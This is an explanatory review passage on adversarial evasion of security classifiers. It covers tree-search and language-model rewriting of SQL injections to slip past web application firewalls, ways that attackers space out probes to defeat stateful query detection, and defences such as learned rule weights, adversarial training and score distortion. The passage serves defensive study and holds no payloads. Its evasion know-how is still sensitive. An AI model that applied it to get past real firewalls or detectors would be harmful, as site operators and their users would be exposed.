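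AdvSQLi chooses its changes by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It gives each possible change a priority of

Q/n + c · √(2 · ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the change, Q is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of tries at that point in the search, and c sets how much it favours unfamiliar changes. With c = 1 and N = 10, a change that has failed in four tries has a priority of 1.07. A change that succeeded in one of four tries has 1.32, and one that has failed only once has 2.15, so the program tries that one next. If every answer so far has been "blocked", all the rewards are equal and the formula simply favours the changes that the program has tried least.

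The table shows results for one of the study's two collections of attacks. The success rates cover only attacks that the firewall had blocked in their original form. JSON is a common format for sending structured data.

| Firewall | Original attacks missed | Success after rewriting | Success after rewriting, in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 45% | 80% | 82% |
| Cyber Security Cloud | 37% | 70% | 71% |
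| Fortinet | 14% | 55% | 81% |
| Wallarm | 7% | 34% | 34% |
| Cloudflare | 19% | 32% | 58% |
| AWS | 8% | 14% | nearly 100% |
| ModSecurity | 3% | 11% | 58% |

ModSecurity, which is free and open source, did best on ordinary requests. The JSON column reflects gaps in what the firewalls inspected more than it reflects the rewriting of attacks. AWS missed over 60% of the attacks in JSON even before AdvSQLi changed them, and a ModSecurity researcher explained that their product was designed not to interpret JSON in that part of a request.

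Qu and colleagues reported the flaws to all the vendors. F5 said after three weeks that it had updated its rules, and Wallarm fixed the problem within about a month. Cloudflare said it had "deployed some changes" but would not describe them. AWS promised a change, and Fortinet and Cyber Security Cloud confirmed the flaws and planned improvements. ModSecurity's developers planned to add the missing JSON support. The study gives no success rates for attacks after the fixes, so it is unclear how much the fixes helped against new variants.

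### What the score was worth

The difference between the two studies' results doesn't measure how much seeing a score helps an attacker, because the studies differed in other ways. The 2020 study targeted research classifiers and started from a single injection. The later study used many injections, and most of the commercial firewalls it tested relied mainly on hand-written rules. The two programs also rewrote queries differently, and only AdvSQLi's variants reliably worked.

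The 2024 study contains a better comparison, because Qu and colleagues also attacked neural networks that returned scores. Against two kinds of network they had trained themselves, guided search succeeded about two to four times as often as random search with the same rewriting rules, even though random search was allowed 10,000 attempts and guided search roughly 100. In one case, guided search succeeded 91% of the time and random search 28%. Against the firewalls, which returned only labels, guided search did at most about twice as well as random search and sometimes hardly better. These results fit the idea that scores make a search much more productive, but don't prove it, because the researchers did not test any target both with and without its scores.

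But hiding the score did not make the attack slow. When AdvSQLi got past ModSecurity, it needed about ten requests on average, compared with about 30 for a version of WAF-A-MoLE that searched at random. These averages cover only the injections that both programs managed to disguise, which were presumably the easier ones. A limit of 100 requests a day would have made no difference for those injections.

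An attacker can also build a substitute for the missing score. Demetrio and Costa describe earlier research by Appelt and colleagues, whose program estimated how close each blocked injection was to being allowed. A search can use these estimates in place of real scores, but how well it works depends on their accuracy.

### Choosing a paranoia level

ModSecurity usually runs with the Core Rule Set, a free collection of hand-written rules that several commercial firewalls also use. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as a comment placed where attackers often put one. A rule that matches a request adds 2 to 5 points to the request's score, depending on how serious the attack would be, and the firewall blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. The recommended threshold is 5, so a single match with a critical rule is enough to block a request.

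The operator also chooses one of four paranoia levels, which determine how many rules are active. Core Rule Set's *Paranoia Levels* describes level 1 as suitable for any website, with very few false alarms. Level 2 suits a shop that holds customers' details, and level 3 suits an online bank. Level 4 detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic.

At higher levels, the operator has to write exceptions that switch off particular rules for particular parts of the site. This can take many weeks at level 4, and the Core Rule Set project warns that managers may turn the whole rule set off if customers complain before the work is done. The operator can avoid this by first running a higher level's rules without blocking, much like Microsoft's audit mode, and writing exceptions for the false alarms. Raising the threshold to 10 instead would let through any attack that matches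 only one rule, because such an attack never scores more than 5.

Folini also considered keeping most visitors at level 1 and moving anyone who triggers a rule to level 2. This would make further probing harder without affecting other visitors. But a visitor who triggered a rule by accident would then face more false alarms. If the operator is sure that level 1 never raises false alarms, it would be simpler to block anyone who triggers a rule.

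Level 1 still misses a fair number of ordinary attacks. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), researchers sent 901 SQL injections from a widely used security scanner to a test site behind ModSecurity. At level 1, the firewall missed 109 (12%).

### Learning how much each rule should count

Experts set each rule's points by judging how dangerous the attack is, not how reliably the rule recognises it. A rule that looks for apostrophes might detect a serious attack, but it would also match the surname O'Brien. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) kept the rules and used machine learning to set the points.

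They recorded which of the Core Rule Set's 62 rules for SQL injection matched each request in a set of labelled examples. A linear model then learned a weight for each rule. For a request, the score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₂x₆₂ + b,

where x is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it doesn't, w is the rule's weight and b is a constant. A rule that often matches benign requests gets a low weight, and it can even get a negative one if it matches them more often than attacks. One version of the training pushes unhelpful weights to zero, which removed between 25 and 33 of the 62 rules. An operator can put the learned weights into an existing firewall without replacing it.

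The researchers then added adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacks made to evade it. They ran WAF-A-MoLE against the trained model, labelled the resulting variants as malicious, added them to the training examples and retrained the model. They tested each version of the firewall on new variants made specifically to evade it, with up to 2,000 queries for each variant and full access to the score.

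This table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The "queries" columns use computer-generated database queries, and the "requests" columns use benign requests based on real web traffic. For the standard points, the table gives the rate at the best paranoia level in each case. The other two rows use all the rules and one type of linear model.

| Firewall | Queries: ordinary attacks | Queries: evasive variants | Requests: ordinary attacks | Requests: evasive variants |
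|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard points | 67% | 46% | 93% | 60% |
| Learned weights | 87% | 64% | 99% | 70% |
| Learned weights and adversarial training | 85% | 83% | 99% | 93% |

Learning the weights mainly improved detection of ordinary attacks, while adversarial training mainly improved detection of evasive ones. Adversarial training only slightly reduced detection of ordinary attacks. The paper's summary reports an improvement of up to 85% against evasive variants, which is a relative figure because the best model's detection rate rose from 46% to 85%.

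With the standard points, a higher paranoia level did not reliably help. For the web requests, detection fell from 93% at level 1 to 76% at level 4, because the extra rules matched so many benign requests that the researchers had to raise the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 1%. This comparison somewhat understates level 4's performance, since an operator would write exceptions for many of those false alarms. Even the 1% rate in the table would be far too high for most websites.

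The gain against evasive variants may also be partly specific to WAF-A-MoLE, which produced all the evasive variants in the test. Floris and colleagues found that the retrained model relied more on rules that WAF-A-MoLE could not avoid triggering. It also relied more on rules that the program's changes triggered by accident, which another rewriting program might not trigger. The experiment also did not show that every evasive variant still worked.

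Another method limits the size of the model's weights and needs no evasive examples. If an attacker can change whether λ of the rules match, the score changes by at most λ times the largest weight, so smaller weights force the attacker to get round more rules. Lowd and Meek had already shown the danger of a few very large weights in spam filters. With limited weights and no adversarial training, Floris and colleagues detected 98% of the evasive variants of web requests, better than the adversarially trained model in the table. But the same method detected only 59% of the generated queries with all the rules active.

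Learned weights may have another advantage, which the study did not measure. Anyone can download ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set and test attacks in private, as malware authors do with antivirus products. If a site learns its weights from its own traffic, an attacker's copy no longer matches the firewall exactly, although many variants would probably get past both.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy more in Qu and colleagues' smaller test. They added 1,341 evasive variants to a neural network's training data, which reduced AdvSQLi's success rate from 26% to 18%. The network's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 99.9% to 96.1%, and Qu and colleagues don't report how many of the extra errors were false alarms. Removing comments and standardising capitals before classification avoided this loss of accuracy but reduced AdvSQLi's success rate only to 25%.

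### Injections written by language models

WAF-A-MoLE and AdvSQLi can make only the changes their designers listed, whereas a language model can write new injections without such a list. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) compared six systems based on language models with a traditional generator. The output was tested on ten firewalls, counting each paranoia level as a separate firewall, and on a real MySQL database to see whether it ran. Coraza is a newer open-source firewall that uses the same rules as ModSecurity.

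| Firewall | Share of injections allowed, lowest to highest of the seven generators |
|---|---|
| WAF-Brain (neural network) | 38–92% |
| CNN-WAF (neural network) | 51–80% |
| Cloudflare | 7–50% |
| AWS | 0–33% |
| ModSecurity, level 1 | 0–16% |
| Coraza, level 1 | 0–15% |
| ModSecurity, levels 2 and 3 | under 0.3% |
| Coraza, levels 2 and 3 | about 2% or less |

The hand-written rules did much better than the two neural networks, which were research prototypes. Level 2 stopped nearly everything, but the study did not measure how many legitimate requests it would have stopped.

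The best generator's published average is 22.7%. That figure counts the MySQL database as an eleventh firewall, so it mixes evading detection with producing valid SQL. The average over the ten actual firewalls is 18.6%.

Between 21% and 64% of the injections ran successfully on the database, depending on the generator. Karakoc and Yilmaz report this separately from evasion, so the share that both evaded the firewall and ran is uncertain. For the best generator, 50% got past Cloudflare and 64% ran, so between 14% and 50% did both. Of the 813 injections from one generator that got past ModSecurity at level 1, about 11% were malformed, and another 29% only added conditions that are always true, which the researchers did not consider a real threat.

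Broken injections barely hinder an attacker, who can test them on a private database and send only those that work. The best generator had this test built in. Another system used a second language model in place of the firewall to give feedback on each attempt. Neither relied on the real firewalls' responses to improve its injections, so hiding those responses would have made little difference.

The quality of the starting injections mattered more than what the model added. Karakoc and Yilmaz tested 11 injections from an earlier study unchanged, and these did better on average than any of the seven generators. When a language model rewrote them, 98% of the results ran on the database, and half got past ModSecurity at level 1. Almost none got past Coraza at the same level, even though both firewalls used the same version of the rules. The difference may come from how the two products process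 a request or how the researchers configured them, so the ModSecurity result may not apply to other installations. The language models were more than a year old when the study appeared in May 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

### Cross-site scripting and variants that no longer work

Web application firewalls also look for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to include a malicious script that runs in other visitors' browsers. In *GenXSS*, Babaey and Ravindran (2025) had a language model write 264 such scripts. They found that 83% were valid, and 80% got past ModSecurity. They then generated 15 new firewall rules, which blocked 86% of the attacks that had succeeded. Since the rules were a response to those same attacks, this result is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones.

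Checking whether a script is valid is easier than checking whether it still does the same thing. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, Gabbireddy and Saha (2026) used a language model to disguise existing scripts, then ran the originals and the variants in a browser. Only 15 of 100 variants behaved like the original. After they trained the model on disguises that worked, the figure rose to 22. Even fixed, hand-written changes preserved the behaviour in only 88 of 200 cases. Splitting up text and inserting comments usually worked, but encoding the script's characters nearly always broke it.

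These failures matter to a defender using the variants for adversarial training, because a broken script trains the classifier to recognise something that isn't an attack. Gabbireddy and Saha added their variants to the training data of a classifier that already detected 99.6% of attacks. Detection fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, whether they added all the variants or only the working ones. However, the variants were a tiny part of a dataset of 37,605 inputs, whereas a quarter to a half of the training attacks in the experiments by Floris and colleagues were evasive. Gabbireddy and Saha's classifier also had almost no room to improve on ordinary attacks, and they did not separately measure how well it detected disguised ones.

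### Describing what a field should contain

A firewall can also learn what each field on a website normally contains, rather than what attacks look like. If a field holds a page number, the firewall can reject anything other than digits, which blocks an SQL injection however it is rewritten. *WAPP* (2026) tests this form of anomaly detection alongside a recent version of the Core Rule Set at level 1. The rules alone stopped all five rewritten SQL injections, but missed all three cross-site scripts and two of three attempts to reach private files. The learned restrictions blocked all five of the missed attacks in tests on a page-number field and a simple search field.

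Free-text fields are much harder to protect. The system allowed a punctuation mark only if it appeared in at least 90% of the normal entries it had learned from. In a field for product reviews, this ruled out commas and exclamation marks, so the firewall rejected "Great product, arrived on time!". In a larger test on a comment field, it blocked all ten attacks but also 39 of 50 legitimate comments. An operator can allow more characters one at a time, but attackers need some of the same characters. Allowing full stops let through a harmless review while the firewall still blocked an attack that needed a slash. However, it would also still reject a customer's comment containing "and/or".

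## Recognising and misleading attackers who probe a classifier

An attacker searching for an injection that a firewall will miss sends many inputs that differ only slightly from one another. Honest users do this much less often, so a defender can store past inputs and refuse to answer near-repeats. This method, called stateful detection, can stop the search before the attacker finds a variant that the classifier would misjudge.

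Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The attacker starts with a picture and looks for a slightly altered copy that the classifier labels differently. People must not notice the alteration, so the probes have to resemble one another. An email or a program can change much more without losing its payload, so experiments on images may make stateful detection look more effective than it would be in a spam filter.

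### Fingerprints that survive small changes

Comparing every new input with every old one in full takes too long. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, needed 23 minutes to compare one large picture with a million others on a six-core server. Their system, also called Blacklight, stores a short fingerprint of each picture instead. For a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it works as follows:

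1. It rounds the picture's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 255, in steps of 50. Most tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long line and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It combines each window with a secret random value and applies a one-way hash function, which turns the window into a number that nobody can feasibly convert back.
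4. It sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with all the stored ones, and flags the picture if more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of any earlier picture.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it replaces about a third of one number in the fingerprint. To reduce the overlap to 25, an attacker would have to disturb about half the windows, which takes at least 76 well-spaced changes, each large enough to alter the rounded value. The attacker can't target just the 50 windows used in the fingerprint, because the secret value determines which ones they are.

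In tests with five attacks on four kinds of image classifier, Blacklight detected most attacks within seven probes on average. It took 19 to 48 probes to detect one attack, which starts from a very different picture and approaches the target slowly. When Blacklight rejected every probe it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 probes. At the default setting, it flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

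Blacklight deletes its fingerprints about once a day to save space and then chooses a new secret value. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next deletion, but even the fastest attack would then take about three years (1,092 deletions).

### One memory for each account, or one for everybody

An earlier defence, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, kept a separate memory for each account. It compared each picture with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and banned the account if they were too close on average. An attacker could therefore send about 50 probes from one account before losing it. If an attack needs N probes and each account allows k of them, the attacker needs about

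m = N / k accounts.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested this with six attacks, which needed between 67 and 1,063 probes. The attacks used 2 to 21 accounts, as the formula predicts with k = 50, and succeeded at least 98% of the time. By the same formula, Lowd and Meek's quicker attack on naive Bayes, with 3,083 probes, would use up 62 accounts. This is a modest expense for attackers who buy accounts in bulk. The defender could ban accounts after fewer similar inputs, but the original study found that this greatly increased false positives.

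A ban stops the attacker from using the same accounts again the next day, which a daily rate limit allows. The defender gains more from a ban if accounts are expensive, but an honest customer also loses more from a false alarm. Blacklight only rejects the suspicious input, so a customer flagged by mistake loses one answer.

Blacklight also compares inputs from all accounts, so buying more accounts doesn't help an attacker. But a larger memory produces more chance matches. Suppose two unrelated honest inputs have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. With 1,000 inputs in an account's memory, a new input has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. With a million inputs in a shared memory the chance is 0.1%, and with 100 million it is nearly 10%. One user could also get another user's input rejected by submitting a near-copy first.

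The shared memory must also cover every place where the attacker can reach the same classifier. If each installation of an email filter records only its own mail, an attacker can spread the probes over many companies. An installed antivirus product is even more vulnerable, because the attacker can erase its memory after each scan.

### Malware variants that do not resemble each other

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) applied stateful detection to malware classifiers that run on the defender's servers. These classifiers recorded whether each feature of a program, such as a call to a particular system function, was present or absent. An attacker can add harmless features in bulk. If one version contains 200 unnecessary functions and the next contains a different 200, they differ in 400 features even though their payload is the same. A defence that looks only for small differences will miss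 that the two versions are related.

MalProtect therefore combines several measurements. Like other stateful defences, it measures the distance between a new program and the most similar earlier one. It counts the features that the new program shares with an earlier one, a number that stays high because the payload's features have to remain. It also checks whether the program has an unusual number of features, and how well an autoencoder can reproduce it. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary examples, so it tends to rebuild strange ones badly. A small model trained on simulated attacks combines the measurements into a decision.

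Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. The attacker saw only the classifier's labels and added features from benign programs to malware. Classifiers with no memory of earlier queries let through over 70% of the attacks on average. Three earlier stateful defences, which they adapted to malware, still let through over 60% in most cases. With MalProtect, the figure never exceeded about 18%, or about 20% when the attacker also had the classifier's training data. An attacker who knew how MalProtect worked, and removed some features at each step to look less suspicious, did hardly any better.

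MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier it protected. PRADA, an earlier defence, flagged so many benign programs that its apparent success against attacks meant little.

MalProtect's decisions depended most on how badly the autoencoder rebuilt a program compared with the training examples, which doesn't use the memory. The measurements of similarity mattered less. MalProtect's advantage over earlier defences thus seems to come largely from anomaly detection, which an honest developer's unusual program could also trigger. The experiments also altered lists of features instead of actual programs. Rashid and Such allowed only changes that should be possible without breaking a program, but they didn't build and run the altered programs.

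MalProtect stored only the last 10,000 inputs. A service that receives a million files a day would fill that memory in under 15 minutes. An attacker who sent one variant every 15 minutes would never have two in memory at once, and could still finish 100 probes, enough for most of the attacks in the study, in about a day. MalProtect could still compare each variant with the training examples, but not with the attacker's earlier probes. A longer memory would prevent this but slow the service down, because the time to check an input grows in proportion to the number stored. With 10,000 stored, a check already took up to about half a second.

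### Measuring the defence by its rejections

An attacker can infer from each rejection that a probe was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this to work out how far apart to space their probes. Their program sends groups of probes at different distances from the current picture and counts the rejections. It searches for the smallest distance that avoids most rejections by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, as Lowd and Meek's attack did to find a spam filter's threshold. The program then continues the original attack with probes just far enough apart, and replaces any that the defence still rejects.

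The table shows how often six known attacks succeeded before and after this change. The Blacklight columns cover small images. The malware columns cover a defence that converts a program's code into a grid of numbers and keeps a separate record of each account's inputs.

| Attack | Answers it uses | Blacklight: original | Blacklight: spaced out | Malware: original | Malware: spaced out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
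| NES | scores | 0% | 99% | 10% | 97% |
| Square | scores | 0% | 93% | 57% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0% | 82% | 0% | 100% |
| QEBA | labels | 0% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| SurFree | labels | 0% | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| Boundary | labels | 0% | 98% | 0% | 30% |

The original attacks stopped at their first rejection, so the difference looks larger than it would for a persistent attacker. SurFree reached 79% against Blacklight just by replacing rejected probes, without measuring the distance first, but the other five attacks on Blacklight mostly needed the measurement. In the malware test, Feng and colleagues altered the grid of numbers and did not report whether the altered programs would run.

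The extra probes cost little. On small pictures, NES needed about 900 probes against an undefended classifier and 1,540 against Blacklight. At commercial prices for image classification, getting past the defence added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack.

Attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with PIHA, a similar defence that uses a different fingerprint. The method also worked on text. Blacklight had cut the success rate of an attack that replaces words with synonyms from 100% to 0%. Spacing out the probes raised it to 78%, but the attacker had to change 20% of the words on average. Changing that many words could ruin a carefully written message, but it would matter less to a spammer who only adds padding.

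*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a way past Blacklight that needs fewer test probes. The attacker changes one randomly chosen value in every window by enough to survive the rounding, so hardly any of a picture's hashes match earlier ones. This requires an estimate of the window length and the size of the rounding steps, but not the secret value. Li and colleagues had considered a similar attack and concluded that the changes would soon become too visible. In their test, the attacker exceeded the limit on changes after 23 probes if no two fingerprints shared any numbers, and after 533 if they could share up to 25.

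A security classifier can hide that it has detected probing better than an image service can. MalProtect returns "malware" whenever it detects probing, and a firewall can similarly block the request. The attacker then can't tell whether a variant failed because it looked malicious or because it resembled an earlier one. However, the attacker can use harmless files to check whether the service compares new queries with earlier ones. If it accepts a harmless file and then blocks a near-copy, it probably does, and the attacker can use more harmless files to measure how different a query must be to avoid being blocked. The service could prevent this by always accepting near-copies of harmless files, but it would then rely on the classifier to decide which files are harmless, and the attacker is already trying to fool the classifier.

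### Why a stricter threshold costs so much

If attackers space out their probes, a defender can respond by flagging inputs that are less similar to one another. When Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, or 7,000 more wrongly flagged inputs per million.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) explains the difficulty with a simple model. An input consists of d numbers, and the defence rounds each to the nearest whole number. This divides the space of possible inputs into boxes with sides of length 1. The defence flags an input if it falls in the same box as an earlier one, meaning that all d rounded numbers match.

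Each honest input belongs near the centre of its own box, but random variation sometimes puts it in another. In the model, these cases count as false positives, so an honest input lands in its own box with probability 1 − fp, where fp is the false positive rate. An attacker makes a probe by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each number in an honest input, so a larger β spreads the probes more widely.

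The attacker evades detection if the probe leaves the box. This is hardest from the exact centre, where a number has to move by more than 0.5. The chance that one number stays within 0.5 is

s = 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probe stays in the box only if all d numbers stay, which has probability sᵈ. The probability that it leaves is therefore at least 1 − sᵈ. The original input is in its own box with probability 1 − fp, so the chance of evasion is at least (1 − sᵈ)(1 − fp), and

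detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − sᵈ)(1 − fp).

The paper's Theorem 3.1 uses (1 − s)ᵈ, the chance that every number leaves its range, instead of 1 − sᵈ, the chance that at least one does, which is all that evasion requires. The published limit is still true, but it is too weak to be useful when d is large. With β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, both versions give a maximum detection rate of about 69% for d = 1, but for d = 10 the published version gives 99.999% and the corrected one 3%.

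The corrected limit also shows how much the attacker gains from wider spacing. With ten numbers and the same false positive rate, the defence can detect at most 88% of probes when β is 0.2, compared with 3% when β is 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives

detection rate ≤ sᵈ + fp · (1 − sᵈ).

When the probes are so far apart that sᵈ is close to zero, the maximum detection rate roughly equals the false positive rate. To catch 10% of such probes, the defender would have to accept false alarms on nearly 10% of legitimate inputs.

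This toy model assumes exact boxes and well-separated honest inputs. Hooda and colleagues also derived a more general limit, which depends on the average distance between honest inputs. Where honest inputs are close together, the defence needs a strict definition of similarity to avoid false alarms, and attackers can evade it with smaller steps. This is a particular problem for security classifiers, because thousands of people receive the same newsletter and successive versions of a program may be almost identical.

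Hooda and colleagues tested the trade-off only on pictures, using the fingerprints from Blacklight and PIHA. As predicted, spacing the probes more widely lowered the detection rate at any given false positive rate. It also made the answers less useful to the attacker, because the answer for a picture far from the current one gives less information about which small change to make next. Stateful detection works if probes far enough apart to avoid detection are too far apart to guide the search. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, there was usually a distance that avoided detection and still guided the search.

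### Judging the whole sequence

Spaced-out probes are individually less suspicious, but there are still hundreds of them. A defence can therefore examine the similarities across a whole group of inputs. The system in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new input to the most similar earlier one and adds up the similarities within each connected group. If 200 probes each have a similarity of 0.3 to an earlier one, their total is about 60, while two nearly identical legitimate pictures with a similarity of 0.9 have a total of only 0.9. An average would make the legitimate pair look more suspicious than the probes.

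A long series of pictures from an honest user can also have a high total, so a second step examines how the pictures cluster. An attacker typically tries many variations around one picture, then moves to a better picture and starts again, which produces tighter clusters than an honest user's pictures form. In one test, removing this second step raised the average false positive rate from almost zero to 5.3%.

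The spaced-out attacks succeeded 4% of the time on average against Query Provenance Analysis, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Query Provenance Analysis also wrongly flagged only 0.23% of successive frames from online videos, which are honest inputs that resemble one another, whereas Blacklight flagged 32% and PIHA 24%. However, Feng and colleagues had designed the attack in these tests to beat the older defences. Attacks on Blacklight had also succeeded 0% of the time until somebody designed one to beat it.

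The system needs about 20 probes to recognise an ordinary attack, which is early enough if the attack takes a thousand. But some of the attacks on small pictures succeeded within ten probes, and AdvSQLi also needed only about ten requests on average when it got past ModSecurity. A defence that waits for a pattern of 20 inputs would often be too late, and it would not detect an attacker who tested on a surrogate model and sent one finished input.

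False alarms are less of a problem here than in Axelsson's example, because one search produces many suspicious inputs. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, including 5,000 probes from an attacker. Query Provenance Analysis had an average detection rate of 96% for ordinary attacks and a false positive rate of 0.04%. At those rates it would flag 4,800 probes and about 400 legitimate inputs, so over 90% of its alarms would be correct. But on a day without probing, it would still raise about 400 alarms, all of them false.

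Lee and colleagues' defence, published in June 2026, also groups similar inputs but then examines how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next probe, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Successive stills from a security camera are also similar, but their scores should vary without such a pattern. Once a group contains at least 15 inputs, the defence applies a standard statistical test for correlation over time. The defender can use the scores even if users see only labels.

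For the main test, the researchers mixed probes with 5,000 assorted pictures and 2,000 camera stills. On large pictures, their method detected nearly all the probes, with an average false positive rate of 6%. At its default settings, Blacklight detected 91%, with a false positive rate of 42%, mostly because of the stills. Adjusting its settings eliminated the false positives, but it then detected only 54% of the probes. Even a 6% false positive rate would be far too high for most services, although few would receive so many near-identical pictures.

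The evidence that this defence resists spaced-out probes is weaker. None of those attacks succeeded, but the test covered only 20 pictures from each of two collections. The same attacks failed completely against Blacklight on small pictures, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. This suggests that Lee and colleagues used a weaker version of the attacks. The defence may also be harder to apply to software, because a developer who keeps revising a program and scanning it would submit similar files whose scores gradually change, much as an attacker would.

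### Distorting the scores

Instead of refusing to answer, a defender can give answers that lead the search in the wrong direction. If the service has to provide scores, it can distort them without changing any labels. Many classifiers calculate a raw output z and convert it into a probability with

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the classifier labels an input malicious when its score p exceeds 50%, which happens when z is positive. An attacker's edit reduces z from 2.0 to 1.8, so the score falls from 88% to 86% and the attacker keeps the edit. Now suppose the defender multiplies z by a new random positive number each time, say 0.8 for the original input and 1.3 for the edited one. The scores become 83% and 91%. The edit now appears to raise the score, so the attacker discards it. Both inputs are still labelled malicious, because multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign of z.

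The attacker can send each input several times and average the scores, as Lowd and Meek pointed out for filters that give random wrong answers. Stateful detection would make this harder, because identical inputs are the easiest to recognise. The defender could also calculate the multiplier from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same score. The attacker would then have to average over slightly different inputs.

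A defender can distort a classifier's scores in a regular pattern instead of at random. Feng and colleagues mention Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a 2022 defence that adjusts the scores so that an attacker's small steps towards evading detection look like mistakes. The pattern repeats at regular intervals, so the scores can stay roughly correct overall while misleading anyone who compares two similar inputs. An attacker who suspected this could compare inputs that are further apart, but would then learn less about the effect of any single edit.

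These methods hide information in the scores from attackers, but they also make the scores less reliable for customers. If a company quarantines files that score above 90%, random scaling will make it quarantine some files and release others arbitrarily. A defender whose customers don't need scores can avoid the problem by withholding them.

Neither approach does much against attackers who use only labels. In the tests for Query Provenance Analysis, NES, which uses scores, needed an average of 707 probes against an undefended classifier of small pictures, and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, needed 1,246. On large pictures, NES needed 14,324 and HopSkipJump 13,237. The comparison is rough because the two attacks measure changes to a picture differently, but it suggests that making scores useless would not even double the attacker's work, and sometimes would not increase it at all.

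To mislead these attackers, the defender has to give wrong labels. Feng and colleagues point out that choosing those labels at random is dangerous. If an image service answers a repeated picture with a random label, an attacker can obtain a wrong label without changing the picture. For a security classifier, a random "benign" label would let a real attack through. It is safer to label every suspected probe malicious, as MalProtect does, but an honest user whose file resembles an earlier one will then be wrongly told that it is malware instead of being asked to try again later.

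## Attacks absent from the training data

Stateful detection and distorted scores hinder only attackers who must search for a working variant. An attack that the classifier never learned to recognise may get through on the first attempt. The defender then depends on how well the classifier handles inputs unlike its training examples.

Researchers test classifiers on attacks absent from the training data in two ways. They can disguise a known attack in a way the training data didn't include, for example by sending a familiar exploit in smaller packets. Or they can leave out a whole kind of attack, for example by training a classifier on password guessing and traffic floods, then testing it on port scans. Papers use the term "zero-day" for both, but a classifier can be good at detecting known attacks in new disguises and still miss most attacks of a new kind.

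### New disguises for known attacks

Homoliak, Teknös and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations*, studied classifiers that use statistics about each connection, such as the sizes and timing of its packets, without reading the packets' contents. In a virtual laboratory, they attacked six outdated network services directly, then repeated the attacks with 17 disguises. Each disguise delayed, dropped, damaged, duplicated, reordered or split packets, or combined several of these changes. Network software is built to cope with such faults, so the same disguise can work with many exploits without the attacker rewriting them. They discarded combinations that made an attack fail.

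Researchers collected 162 connections from direct attacks, 478 from disguised attacks and 10,805 legitimate ones, mostly from a university network. They trained five classifiers on the direct attacks and legitimate traffic, then retrained them with disguised attacks added. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes.

| Classifier | Direct attacks detected | Disguised attacks detected | All attacks, before retraining | All attacks, after retraining | False positive rate, before and after |
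|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 97.5% | 81.8% | 86.1% | 98.6% | 8.14%, 3.75% |
| Logistic regression | 71.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 97.5% | 0.20%, 1.68% |
| Naive Bayes with kernels | 98.2% | 52.3% | 64.4% | 98.8% | 0.02%, 0.99% |
| Decision tree | 95.7% | 36.6% | 52.0% | 98.4% | 0.09%, 0.19% |
| SVM | 82.7% | 15.9% | 26.3% | 99.5% | 0.01%, 0.13% |

According to the paper's summary, the disguises reduced detection by 7.8 to 66.8 percentage points, and retraining improved it by 4.21 to 73.3 points while false positives rose by 0.1 to 1.48 points. The 66.8-point drop was for the SVM, which missed about four-fifths of the attacks it had been detecting. The 4.21 figure is for naive Bayes and doesn't match the paper's tables, which imply a gain of 12.5 points. The other four classifiers gained at least 31 points. The false-positive range covers only those four, since the naive Bayes rate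 fell.

An increase of 1.48 percentage points means 14,800 more false alarms per million legitimate connections, compared with 1,200 more for the SVM. Real rates could be higher, because Homoliak and colleagues removed any university traffic that two rule-based monitors had flagged at medium or high severity. This kept real attacks out of the legitimate examples, but probably also removed harmless connections that looked suspicious.

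The retraining data included examples of the same disguises used in the test. The researchers had also chosen new features with the disguised attacks in mind. With the old features, retraining helped much less, and naive Bayes detected fewer attacks than before.

Homoliak and colleagues tested classifiers on disguises they had not seen by leaving one of 17 out of the training data at a time. Average detection across the five classifiers was above 93% for 16 of the disguises. But a classifier tested on eight-second delays had still trained on one-second delays. When the researchers left out all versions of a technique, detection stayed above 97% for six of the seven techniques. For the seventh, splitting packets, it fell to 81%, and the SVM detected 61%. Most of the features depended on packet length, which splitting changes directly.

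### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

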